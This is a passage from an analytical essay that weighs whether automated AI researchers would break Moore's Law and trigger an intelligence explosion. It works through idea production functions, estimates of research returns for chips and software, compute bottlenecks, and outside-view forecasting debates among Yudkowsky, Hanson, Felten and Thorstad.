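Rising difficulty would exactly cancel the gain from faster researchers only if each doubling took twice as much thought as the one before. Researchers whose own speed doubled each time would then still need 18 months per doubling. But human researchers, working at constant speed, would have taken 18 months for one doubling, 36 for the next and 72 for the one after, and the tenth would have taken 768 years. Yudkowsky replies that any smooth difficulty curve steep enough to prevent the speed-up would also have prevented Moore's Law. The curve would have to bend suddenly just as machines took over the research, and there is no particular reason to expect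 that.

The reply works only if the amount of human research stayed roughly constant, but Bloom and colleagues found that the number of researchers has grown 18-fold since the early 1970s. Spread over some twenty doublings, that growth implies that each doubling took about 15% more research effort than the last. Difficulty therefore rose, but far too slowly to cancel a doubling of researchers' speed. If each doubling takes 15% more work and the researchers do it twice as fast, the doublings take 18 months, then a little over 10, then about 6, and so on, for a total of about 42 months instead of 36.

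This calculation counts one researcher working at double speed as equal to two researchers. Yudkowsky thinks the faster one is worth more, because each discovery builds on earlier ones. Intel has not doubled its research staff to get new chips in half the time, which suggests doubling the staff would not work. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that the number of people was the only input that grew.

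### Engineers who were never a fixed input

Tim Tyler, a commenter on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, thought the argument got the history wrong because Moore's Law was already the product of a self-improving system. Engineers' biology had not changed, but their culture, software and machines had improved the whole time. Intel's chips also helped people outside Intel who wrote the software and built the equipment that Intel used. If computers had been speeding up chip design for decades, the measured 18-month doubling time already included their help, and there was less reason to expect a break in the trend when they did more of the work.

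Kurzweil's 2005 equations express the same idea. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. The equations give ordinary exponential growth in both the past and the future, and they do not change when machines do the research. Kurzweil also derived a faster curve, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. One derivation adds money and other resources that increase exponentially on their own, and another adds a network effect that makes knowledge somewhat more productive as it accumulates. Sandberg finds it unclear why the resources in the first derivation should not also depend on knowledge. If they did, that model would also reach infinity at a finite date.

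In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers only computers from 1998, or sealed machines from 2018. He guessed that the older computers would lengthen the doubling time of Moore's Law from 18 months to 19, and that the newer ones would shorten it to 17. But if the engineers themselves ran on chips from six doublings ahead, he argued, progress would immediately go 64 times as fast. On this view, the feedback from faster chips to chip research is much stronger when the researchers run on the chips than when they only use them.

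A former Intel employee who signed as Jed and had worked in process engineering disagreed with the guess. Designers rely on physical simulations to find what limits a chip's speed, and more computing power allows better simulations. Jed estimated that design cycles would run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. In practice, the cycles had stayed about the same length because chips had become hundreds of times more complex, which used up the extra computing power. Yudkowsky admitted he'd had no idea that chip makers depended so heavily on simulation.

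If Jed is right, the difficulty of chip design did rise roughly in step with computing power, much as Kurzweil suggested, and this weakens the argument. Suppose each doubling of computing power made every researcher 30% more productive. Together with the 15% growth in effort, this means each doubling took about one and a half times as much work as the last. Researchers running on the chips would lose the 30% gain, because if they think twice as fast and their computers run twice as fast, a simulation still takes just as long in their own hours. Their doublings would take 18 months, then 13.5, then about 10, and the whole series would add up to about six years. There would still be a break, but a gentler one. It would disappear only if better tools and extra people together had been doubling the effective research input with every doubling of the chips.

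Nobody in the exchange had an industry-wide estimate of that combined figure. Hanson, also commenting on the 2008 post, objected that the model left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models, and that a loop in which each factor boosts the next need not accelerate. The argument therefore needs a measurement, of the kind studied in growth economics, of how fast difficulty has risen compared with all the inputs that overcame it.

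### Waiting for experiments and factories

Jed was less sure whether more computing power would do much to speed up the shrinking of the transistors themselves. It would probably help, but that work involves a lot of physical experimentation, and much of it, such as waiting for a furnace to heat up, would take just as long even with a million-fold increase in thinking speed.

Suppose 12 of the 18 months are thinking time and 6 are waiting time that nothing can shorten. As the researchers speed up, successive doublings take 18, 12, 9, 7.5 months and so on, approaching 6. Growth ends up exponential again, at three times the old rate, and never reaches infinity. If 17 of the 18 months are waiting time, the doubling time never falls below 17 months, and the old forecast stays nearly right for a long time.

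Yudkowsky concedes much of this. Robots and sensors have improved more slowly than computers, so researchers who thought much faster would soon be waiting for their equipment. Astronomers who thought twice as fast might get little more done, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. But most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, which suggests that researchers are the limiting factor there. In astronomy and high-energy physics, where the apparatus is the limit, every minute of its time is booked. This test helps his argument less for chips, because chip factories run day and night.

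Yudkowsky also expects more investment in faster laboratory equipment once it becomes the main limit on research. There has been little reason to build very fast equipment for people who think at human speed. Researchers could also get more out of the data they already have. But better equipment takes time to build, and Yudkowsky accepts that this delay might hold back an AI's growth over short periods. The size of the break in the trend therefore depends on what share of the work consists of waiting, and how far that share can shrink.

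Hal Finney (1999), a programmer discussing Moravec's equations, argued that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and a growing number of computers and people would lose time to coordination.

### Felten's objection to faster-than-exponential growth

In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (Princeton CITP, January 2018), the computer scientist Ed Felten objected to the growth curve implied by the "Singularity", the supposed moment when machine intelligence takes off beyond human understanding. A literal mathematical singularity requires a doubling time that shrinks to zero. Felten knew of no theoretical basis for expecting one, and wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially over time.

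In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the history. World population once grew at about 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, 0.1% and eventually 1%, so over the long run it grew faster than exponentially. Christiano added that the simplest growth models in which technology depends on the economy predict this pattern. Kurzweil's shrinking doubling times for computation would be another example. But the later population record supports Felten on how such episodes end. Sandberg notes that several researchers fitted world population to hyperbolic curves, which reach infinity at a finite date, and that population has departed from those curves since 1970.

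Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but asked whether the economy still had room to reach growth of 10% or 100% a year. Sandberg compares the infinities in growth models to those in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of the theories without discrediting them elsewhere. An extrapolation of the old Moore's Law would be badly wrong long before the growth formula reached infinity. If the doubling time fell from 18 months to 6, growth would still be exponential, but the increase over six years would be 4,096-fold instead of 16-fold.

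Felten's second post for Princeton CITP makes a stronger argument against an intelligence explosion. Chess programs' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithmic efficiency both grew exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, each doubling of a machine's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to its skill as a designer. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so after time T it has grown roughly as T · log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten found such diminishing returns very plausible and put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

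The shape of the curve in the chess evidence, as with the capabilities indices, depends partly on the choice of units. A 100-point lead in chess ratings means an expected score of 64% at any level of play. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a straight line in ratings is an exponential in odds. Felten's argument also concerns machines that become more intelligent, while the Moore's Law argument needs them only to become faster. A researcher who thinks twice as fast does two years of thinking in one year, however hard it is to build a cleverer researcher. Felten's argument is stronger against the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Thorstad similarly argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions without enough support.

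### A poor guide to the arrival of AI

Yudkowsky doesn't think Moore's Law matters much. In the 2008 post, he calls it "a red herring" and denies that anyone can use it to forecast when AI will arrive. In the 2013 paper, he also rejects the milestone on Kurzweil's chart that put the arrival of AI at the point when computers matched the brain's raw power. A computer with enough power still needs the right algorithms, and the chart didn't show when people would find them.

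Yudkowsky expects better algorithms to count for more than faster chips. His main example is chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, had a rating of 3,202 on a desktop processor that performed 2.4 billion. With a fifth of the computing power, it would be expected to score about 95% against a player of Deep Blue's rating. Yudkowsky also notes that humans did not become the dominant species on Earth by evolving the fastest neurons.

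The other reason is that a new generation of chips needs new factories, which take years to build, while an AI could rewrite its own software or rent more existing computers. When a system can reinvest its gains, small quick improvements beat large slow ones. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 0.1% an hour, which compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year. An AI improving itself would therefore turn to new chip factories only after it had run out of faster options.

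On this view, machine researchers would change the rate of algorithmic progress well before they changed the rate of hardware progress. Transistor counts could stay on their old curve for years while the capability developers got from each chip rose much faster than before. A forecaster who checked only Moore's Law would see no break and would keep using an outdated rate of algorithmic progress to predict what the chips could do.

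## Research effort, rising difficulty and bottlenecks

Growth economists have a standard equation that contains both quantities in this dispute, the effort that researchers put in and the difficulty they face. They call it an idea production function:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and its growth rate is measured in percent per year. R is research effort, usually the number of researchers or the number a research budget could hire. The constant θ only sets the scale.

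The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly further progress gets harder. If β is 1, a team of fixed size achieves half the percentage growth each time A doubles. If β is 0, the same team can sustain exponential growth forever.

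The economist Charles Jones proposed this equation in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Others have since applied it to chips, crops and software.

### When technology supplies its own researchers

If A grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant. The term A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A, so R^λ has to grow equally fast, at λ times the growth rate of R. Therefore

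growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R = λ/β = r

The ratio r measures the returns to research. If r is 2 and effort grows by 5% a year, the technology improves by 10% a year. Unless β is zero, steady progress takes ever more effort.

In this calculation, research effort grows for outside reasons, such as rising budgets. With machine researchers, better technology would itself increase research effort. In the simplest case, research effort R is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates as the technology improves if r is above 1, which means λ is larger than β, and slows if r is below 1. The table shows how long successive doublings take if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 18 months.

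| β | r | Months for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18, 12.7, 9, 6.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 18, 18, 18, 18 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 18, 36, 72, 144 |

The 36-month calculation in the first row, taken from the debate over Moore's Law, does not account for rising difficulty. In the last row, the technology still improves, but only by the same absolute amount each month.

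### The returns to chip research

Bloom and colleagues supplied the best-known figures for chips. They measured progress by transistor counts, which they assumed doubled every two years, or grew about 35% a year with continuous compounding. To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the wages of highly skilled workers. The resulting number of researchers grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5, so β is about 0.2 if λ is 1.

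A β of 0.2 corresponds to the 15% rise in difficulty per doubling that was too small to cancel the gain from faster researchers. Growth would accelerate if research effort rose by more than 15% each time chip density doubled, so effort doesn't have to grow as fast as density.

Bloom and colleagues showed that ideas are getting harder to find, but their results for chips still leave a lot of room for acceleration. Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold because the industry expanded its research so quickly and went through so many doublings. For the US economy as a whole, they put β at 3.4, so r is only about 0.3, and each doubling of the economy's productivity makes further growth more than ten times as hard.

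The estimate of r for chips depends on whose research is included. Bloom and colleagues' narrowest industry-wide measure of research grew 8-fold, which implies an r of about 7, and their broadest grew 26-fold, which implies about 4.6. Intel's own research grew 347-fold, which would imply about 2.6, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

A more serious problem is that research budgets leave out some of what helps researchers. Bloom and colleagues point out that ideas from other fields would make research look more productive, so omitting them can't explain the decline in research productivity they found. But omitting an input that was growing makes the estimate of r too high. Computer simulation, which the former Intel employee Jed described, is one such input. If it made researchers 30% more productive with each doubling of computing power, r would fall from 5 to about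 1.7.

The equation also implies that progress slows if research effort stops growing. Suppose the chip industry held its research effort constant, with λ at 1 and β at 0.2. Chip density would grow about 14-fold over the next ten years instead of 32-fold, and 77-fold over twenty years instead of 1,024-fold. After twenty years, a doubling would take almost five years. This slowdown would occur even if researchers remained as capable as before and chips reached no physical limit. To keep Moore's Law going, the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues compare this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

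### What two smooth trends can't show

The growth rates of any two exponential trends have a ratio, whether or not one trend causes the other. If chips had improved at the same rate regardless of how many people worked on them, dividing the growth rates would still have given 5.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole US economy, where productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974. Because the two nearly always rose together, the 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect. They think similar doubts apply to the other cases, including chips. For chips, Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate, so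 the data can't show whether progress sped up when effort did.

Forecasters need only r as long as research effort grows smoothly, but if effort changes suddenly, they need λ and β separately. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.2 in one industry, while λ is 0.25 and β is 0.05 in another. Both have an r of 5, and both would have produced the same history. If research effort suddenly doubled, growth would jump from 35% to 70% a year in the first industry, but only to about 42% in the second. If effort then rose in proportion to the technology, growth would accelerate in both, but much faster in the first.

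### Estimates for software

The evidence is better for at least one piece of software, the open-source chess program Stockfish, whose contributors test proposed changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests per day. They measured output by converting gains in playing strength into the increase in computing speed that would have had the same effect. By these measures, efficiency grew 55% a year and effort grew 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4.

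But neither series was smooth. Efficiency jumped in 2020, for instance, when the program began to evaluate positions with a neural network. A fuller statistical model that used these fluctuations gave estimates of 0.39 for λ, 0.48 for β and 0.83 for r, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. The simple ratio was therefore about three times too high, which put it above the threshold of 1 instead of below it. Dividing growth rates is exact only when both are steady. The r of 5 for chips comes from the same kind of division, and an error of the same size would reduce it to about 1.7.

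Erdil and colleagues also made rougher estimates for four other kinds of software, measuring effort by the number of people publishing papers on each subject.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
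| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but three of the ranges extend below 1. Each estimate also relies on a single figure for progress. To get the figure for SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues took a paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware and combined it with the two-year doubling of Moore's Law. Counting authors leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If computing power grew faster than the number of authors, these estimates of r are too high.

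In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that r is about 1 for today's AI. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They base the figure for research effort on leading developers' staff and the supply of AI chips, both of which had been growing at roughly that rate.

That estimate is exactly at the threshold, but the true value could be well above or below it. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of efficiency growth of 2.5-fold a year for the main phase of training at the largest scale and 10-fold a year for the whole development process. If effort still triples each year, these give an r of about 0.8 and 2.1, respectively. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI assistants, so the growth of effort is uncertain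 too.

Even if r is above 1, progress is guaranteed to accelerate only if research effort rises at least in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculated how much research effort better models would have to add. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. If r is 1, progress accelerates only if those points raise research effort more than 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point added about 9%, so progress would not yet accelerate without growth in other inputs.

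Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising. Their conclusion is sensitive to r. If r were 2.1 instead of 1, the required gain would be about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate AI progress after AI systems take over AI research. The main inputs are r, the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns from having many researchers work in parallel. They call the model "extremely basic" and say they put little faith in its specific numbers.

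An estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt illustrates why research effort need not be proportional to efficiency. He suggests that a million-fold gain in efficiency might mean 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. The greater number and speed increase the total amount of thinking only 4,000-fold. How much of the remaining difference the gain in capability makes up depends on how much more a cleverer researcher contributes.

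### Researchers without enough computers

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If software improves but the supply of chips stays fixed, a company could have a thousand times as many automated researchers sharing the same computing power for experiments. How much more progress they would make depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, or learn from small ones. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits what the other can achieve. A common formula for research effort R, with labour L and compute K equally important at the start, is

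R = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of L × K. The table shows research effort when labour increases but compute stays at 1.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

In the first column, no amount of extra labour can more than double research effort.

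Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined this formula with the idea production function, assuming that AI systems could fully replace human researchers and that compute stayed fixed. If σ is above 1, the condition for explosive growth is the familiar r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's share of research has to exceed 1, so r has to exceed 2 when that share is one half. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Even a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

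They then tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. A company that can easily replace staff with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. In 27 yearly observations, compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. This implies a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute would be strong substitutes.

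Their second version counted experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. Those models have grown so fast that each such experiment now costs more relative to staff, even though chips have become cheaper. Companies still put a growing share of their spending into experiments, as if staff could not replace them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

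The same data imply that an explosion is either possible or almost ruled out, depending on what researchers need compute for. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the version in which an explosion is possible. But if that version were correct, adding the size of the companies' training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate of σ, and it did.

The second version has a serious flaw in its data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which the second version needed to measure. The ratio is also doubtful, because Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

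Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle the matter by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. An easier option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Either method would provide a comparison in which one input changes and the other doesn't, which the historical data lack.

The trend could still break with σ below 1. In the example with σ at 0.5, research effort can rise to at most twice its original level. If compute had a weight of 10% in the formula instead of 50%, the ceiling would be ten times the original level. Progress could then become several times faster without ever becoming explosive.

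Work that only humans can do limits progress in the same way as waiting for equipment. If it makes up 20% of a research project, AI systems can make the project at most five times as fast, even if they do their part instantly. To make it ten times as fast, they also have to take over half of the human work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a growth model with separate parameters for how strongly better technology increases AI research per unit of compute and how quickly it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The model assumes that research tasks are complements and leaves out the need for experiments.

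Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven automation to produce growth spurts. AI systems will probably make the quickest gains on problems where they can easily check the results, such as making a program run faster. But a program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can improve only twofold. Once the easy gains run out, progress slows unless AI systems have also learned to do the harder parts. A trend fitted during a spurt would then overestimate later progress.

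### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad draws on several of these difficulties to argue against a version of the singularity hypothesis in which self-improving AI systems become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often slows down, as world population growth did.

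Thorstad mainly criticizes two philosophers. One of them, David Chalmers, had argued that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent machines, citing Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than an average person but helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of a field, when many easy discoveries remained, is no evidence about later stages, so it can't be used to estimate β in the equation.

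Nick Bostrom supposed that the capacity of AI systems could double every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with past progress in hardware and software. This amounts to setting β to zero. Thorstad points to the 18-fold increase in chip research as evidence that effort was far from constant. He adds that even a slow decline in research productivity adds up to a very large one over many cycles of self-improvement.

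Thorstad is right about the history, but with a β as low as 0.2, falling research productivity does not by itself prevent acceleration. His conclusion holds only if r is below 1 or research effort rises much more slowly than the technology.

Another of Thorstad's objections supports the second possibility. He cites a survey that found linear gains from exponential growth in computing power in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, the same pattern Felten saw in chess. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. If intelligence grows this slowly, better hardware may add little to research ability.

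There are two replies to Thorstad's objection. Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had supplied a plausible performance measure with consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon has since provided one, although its exponential growth also depends partly on the choice of units. The second reply is that, as with Felten's argument, extra research effort doesn't have to come from greater intelligence. If an AI researcher needs half as much compute to run, a company can run two on the same hardware. This avoids the objection, but it makes an intelligence explosion depend on whether many researchers can work in parallel and whether they have enough compute for experiments.

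Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered two possible bottlenecks: the months it takes to train a new model from scratch and the compute needed for experiments. They found possible workarounds for both, and thought the evidence on AI algorithms suggested that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But they claim only that a runaway loop could happen, and whether experiments would be a bottleneck remains unresolved because estimates of σ conflict.

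Finally, Thorstad argues that physical limits eventually stop rapid growth. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, packing more of them together creates too much heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits are a good reason to doubt that chips will improve by many more orders of magnitude, but that doubt applies to extending the old trend as well as to predicting an explosion. Thorstad notes that many forecasters expected Moore's Law to end during the 2020s, and that most of the others thought it had already ended.

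## The case for extending the curve anyway

Growth economics produces a wide range of forecasts because its key quantities are so uncertain. Forecasters can extend a trend line without estimating those quantities, and anyone can check how accurate such forecasts have been. The case for extending the curve rests on that record and on psychological research into the errors people make when they forecast from details.

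### The outside view

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the business scholar Dan Lovallo, contrasts two ways to forecast. People who take the inside view work from the plans and details of the case at hand, while those who take the outside view look up how a set of similar cases, called the reference class, turned out and ignore what is special about this one. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

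LessWrong's *outside view* describes Japanese students who expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and actually finished one day before it. Imagining a task in more detail can make predictions worse. Yudkowsky mentions experiments in which people who pictured where and how they would do their Christmas shopping made more optimistic and less accurate predictions of when they would finish.

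In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman recalls a colleague who compared their project team with earlier teams and reached a grim forecast that proved extremely accurate. Kahneman attributes the accuracy to luck. He claims only that this kind of comparison, the outside view, shows roughly where the answer lies if the reference class is properly chosen.

The argument that machine researchers will break Moore's Law is an inside view. It depends on several claims about research, difficulty and equipment, and fails if any essential claim is wrong. If an argument has five independent steps, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 33%.

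### Hanson's growth modes

Since 2008, Robin Hanson has urged Yudkowsky to take the outside view, but Hanson doesn't conclude that growth will continue as before. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted curves to estimates of world economic output over the past two million years and found three long stretches of roughly exponential growth. His later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, puts the doubling times at about 250,000 years for hunting, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry. Farming grew roughly 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry 60 times as fast as farming. The economy doubled nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era. It had already doubled ten times in the industrial era when Hanson wrote the article, so he thought another jump in the growth rate might be overdue.

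Hanson wrote that if the next jump were of similar size, the world economy would double every week to every month. The article's own figures imply slower doubling, since 15 years divided by 60 to 250 is three weeks to three months. The 1998 paper estimated a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, using a model in which the shift from farming to industry is still under way and industry's underlying doubling time is only 6.3 years. A simpler model in the same paper allowed doubling times from under three weeks to four years.

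Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold, compared with 35-fold in the simpler model's forecast and 22-fold in the forecast from Hanson's preferred model. Both models use only 54 data points, most of which rely on rough estimates of ancient populations. A comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* describes such data as so bad that advanced statistics may offer no more insight than verbal debate.

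Another curve fitted to long-run data has failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow around 1970, and the world now has a little over eight billion people. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) describes a similar trend in economic growth. An economist in ancient Egypt, Rome or Victorian England who extended it would have predicted infinite output in the early twenty-first century. The acceleration depended on larger economies supporting more people, who produced more ideas. Once people in richer countries chose to have fewer children, a trend based on thousands of years of data ended within a few decades.

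### Which record to extend

Yudkowsky objects that everyone who takes the outside view of this subject seems to choose a different reference class and get a different answer. Extending the record of chips gives the old Moore's Law, while extending Hanson's record of growth modes gives a jump to an economy that doubles within weeks. Someone in an online discussion put the Singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, with a 0% success rate. People who disagree about causes can look for evidence on each cause, but Yudkowsky doesn't know what people who disagree about reference classes could do next.

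Yudkowsky also finds the answers too specific, and doubts that anyone can know the doubling time of the next growth mode to within a factor of about ten. He admits that this objection is suspect, because he is in effect saying that nobody else can know what he doesn't know. His better argument is that experiments support the outside view for cases that closely resemble past ones, such as this year's Christmas shopping. The outside view should work less well for a new case that differs from the old cases more than they differ from one another. Research done by machines could easily be such a case, since humans did the research behind every trend in the record.

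People who agree on the data can still disagree about which curve to fit. Economists usually assume that productivity grows exponentially, but Jones, López-Salido and Philippon found strong evidence from many countries and periods that it grows by a constant amount (*Is Growth Additive?*, 2026). If productivity has risen from 1 to 1.2 in a decade, five more decades would take it to 2.2 with constant additions and to about 3 with exponential growth.

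### Testing concepts where data are plentiful

Hanson also argues that causal forecasters should test new concepts on familiar cases with plenty of data before applying them to the distant future, because it is easy to invent mechanisms and hard to tell whether they are useful. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he calls the far future "just the wrong place to try new things". *Vet Abstractions*, on Overcoming Bias, repeats this as his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. By this standard, a count of transistors is a better basis for a forecast than an underlying difficulty curve that nobody has observed.

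Yudkowsky replied that past data usually fit more than one explanation. The data on Moore's Law fit an explanation based on calendar time, one based on researchers' thinking time, and one in which investment grew exponentially with diminishing returns. A forecaster who extends the curve by calendar time is also choosing one of these explanations.

Yudkowsky then asked what would have happened to Moore's Law if computers had been able to run human-equivalent researchers from 1970 onwards, and which well-tested concepts Hanson would use to answer. Hanson pointed to a growth model he had developed in which computers do the work of people. Yudkowsky objected that Moore's Law was an external input to the model, which also left out minds that think faster than humans. He asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before it stopped counting as well tested.

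Hanson later answered a similar complaint by saying that leaving out a factor does not mean treating it as negligible, and that models usually have to leave out important factors. Yudkowsky agreed, but argued that Hanson's estimates would be too low because faster, larger and better-designed minds would all increase growth. But other omitted factors would reduce growth, including slow laboratory equipment and a shortage of computing power for experiments.

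Hanson's rule is also less of an obstacle to causal models than it was in 2008, because economists have since tested the idea production function on real data. Their estimates are imprecise, but the concepts are no longer new. Hanson uses causal arguments too. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's list of 15 reasons to doubt that one small AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, including that progress in algorithms seemed to be driven by progress in hardware.

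### How well past extrapolations did

Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested simple forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. The data for each technology cover yearly costs and production over 10 to 39 years. For every possible pair of starting and target years, the researchers fitted each rule to the data up to the starting year and compared its forecast with what happened in the target year. This method, called hindcasting, tests each rule on data that were not used to fit it.

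Nagy and colleagues mainly compared a general version of Moore's Law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, with Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law forecast best, but only slightly. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so bad that they dropped it. This is good evidence for simple extrapolation, because adding a plausible cause made the forecasts worse.

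Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, and found that its square root typically grew by about 0.025 a year. The range widens quickly in their forecast for solar electricity, which used data ending in 2009. They expected a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

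Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecast starts from the latest cost, as Hendry recommends, and adds the average change over the last m years. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

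K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from the error in estimating the drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. (A small correction is needed when K is also estimated from a short record.)

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, using over 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. When they adjusted for this, the formula matched the errors well at nearly every horizon.

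The cost of transistors, for example, fell about 39% a year over the 38 years in the sample, and K was 0.24. The table applies the adjusted formula to a forecast based on the last 16 yearly changes, where a typical error means one standard deviation.

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | Typical error | Error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 0.5 |
| 5 | 12-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.6 |
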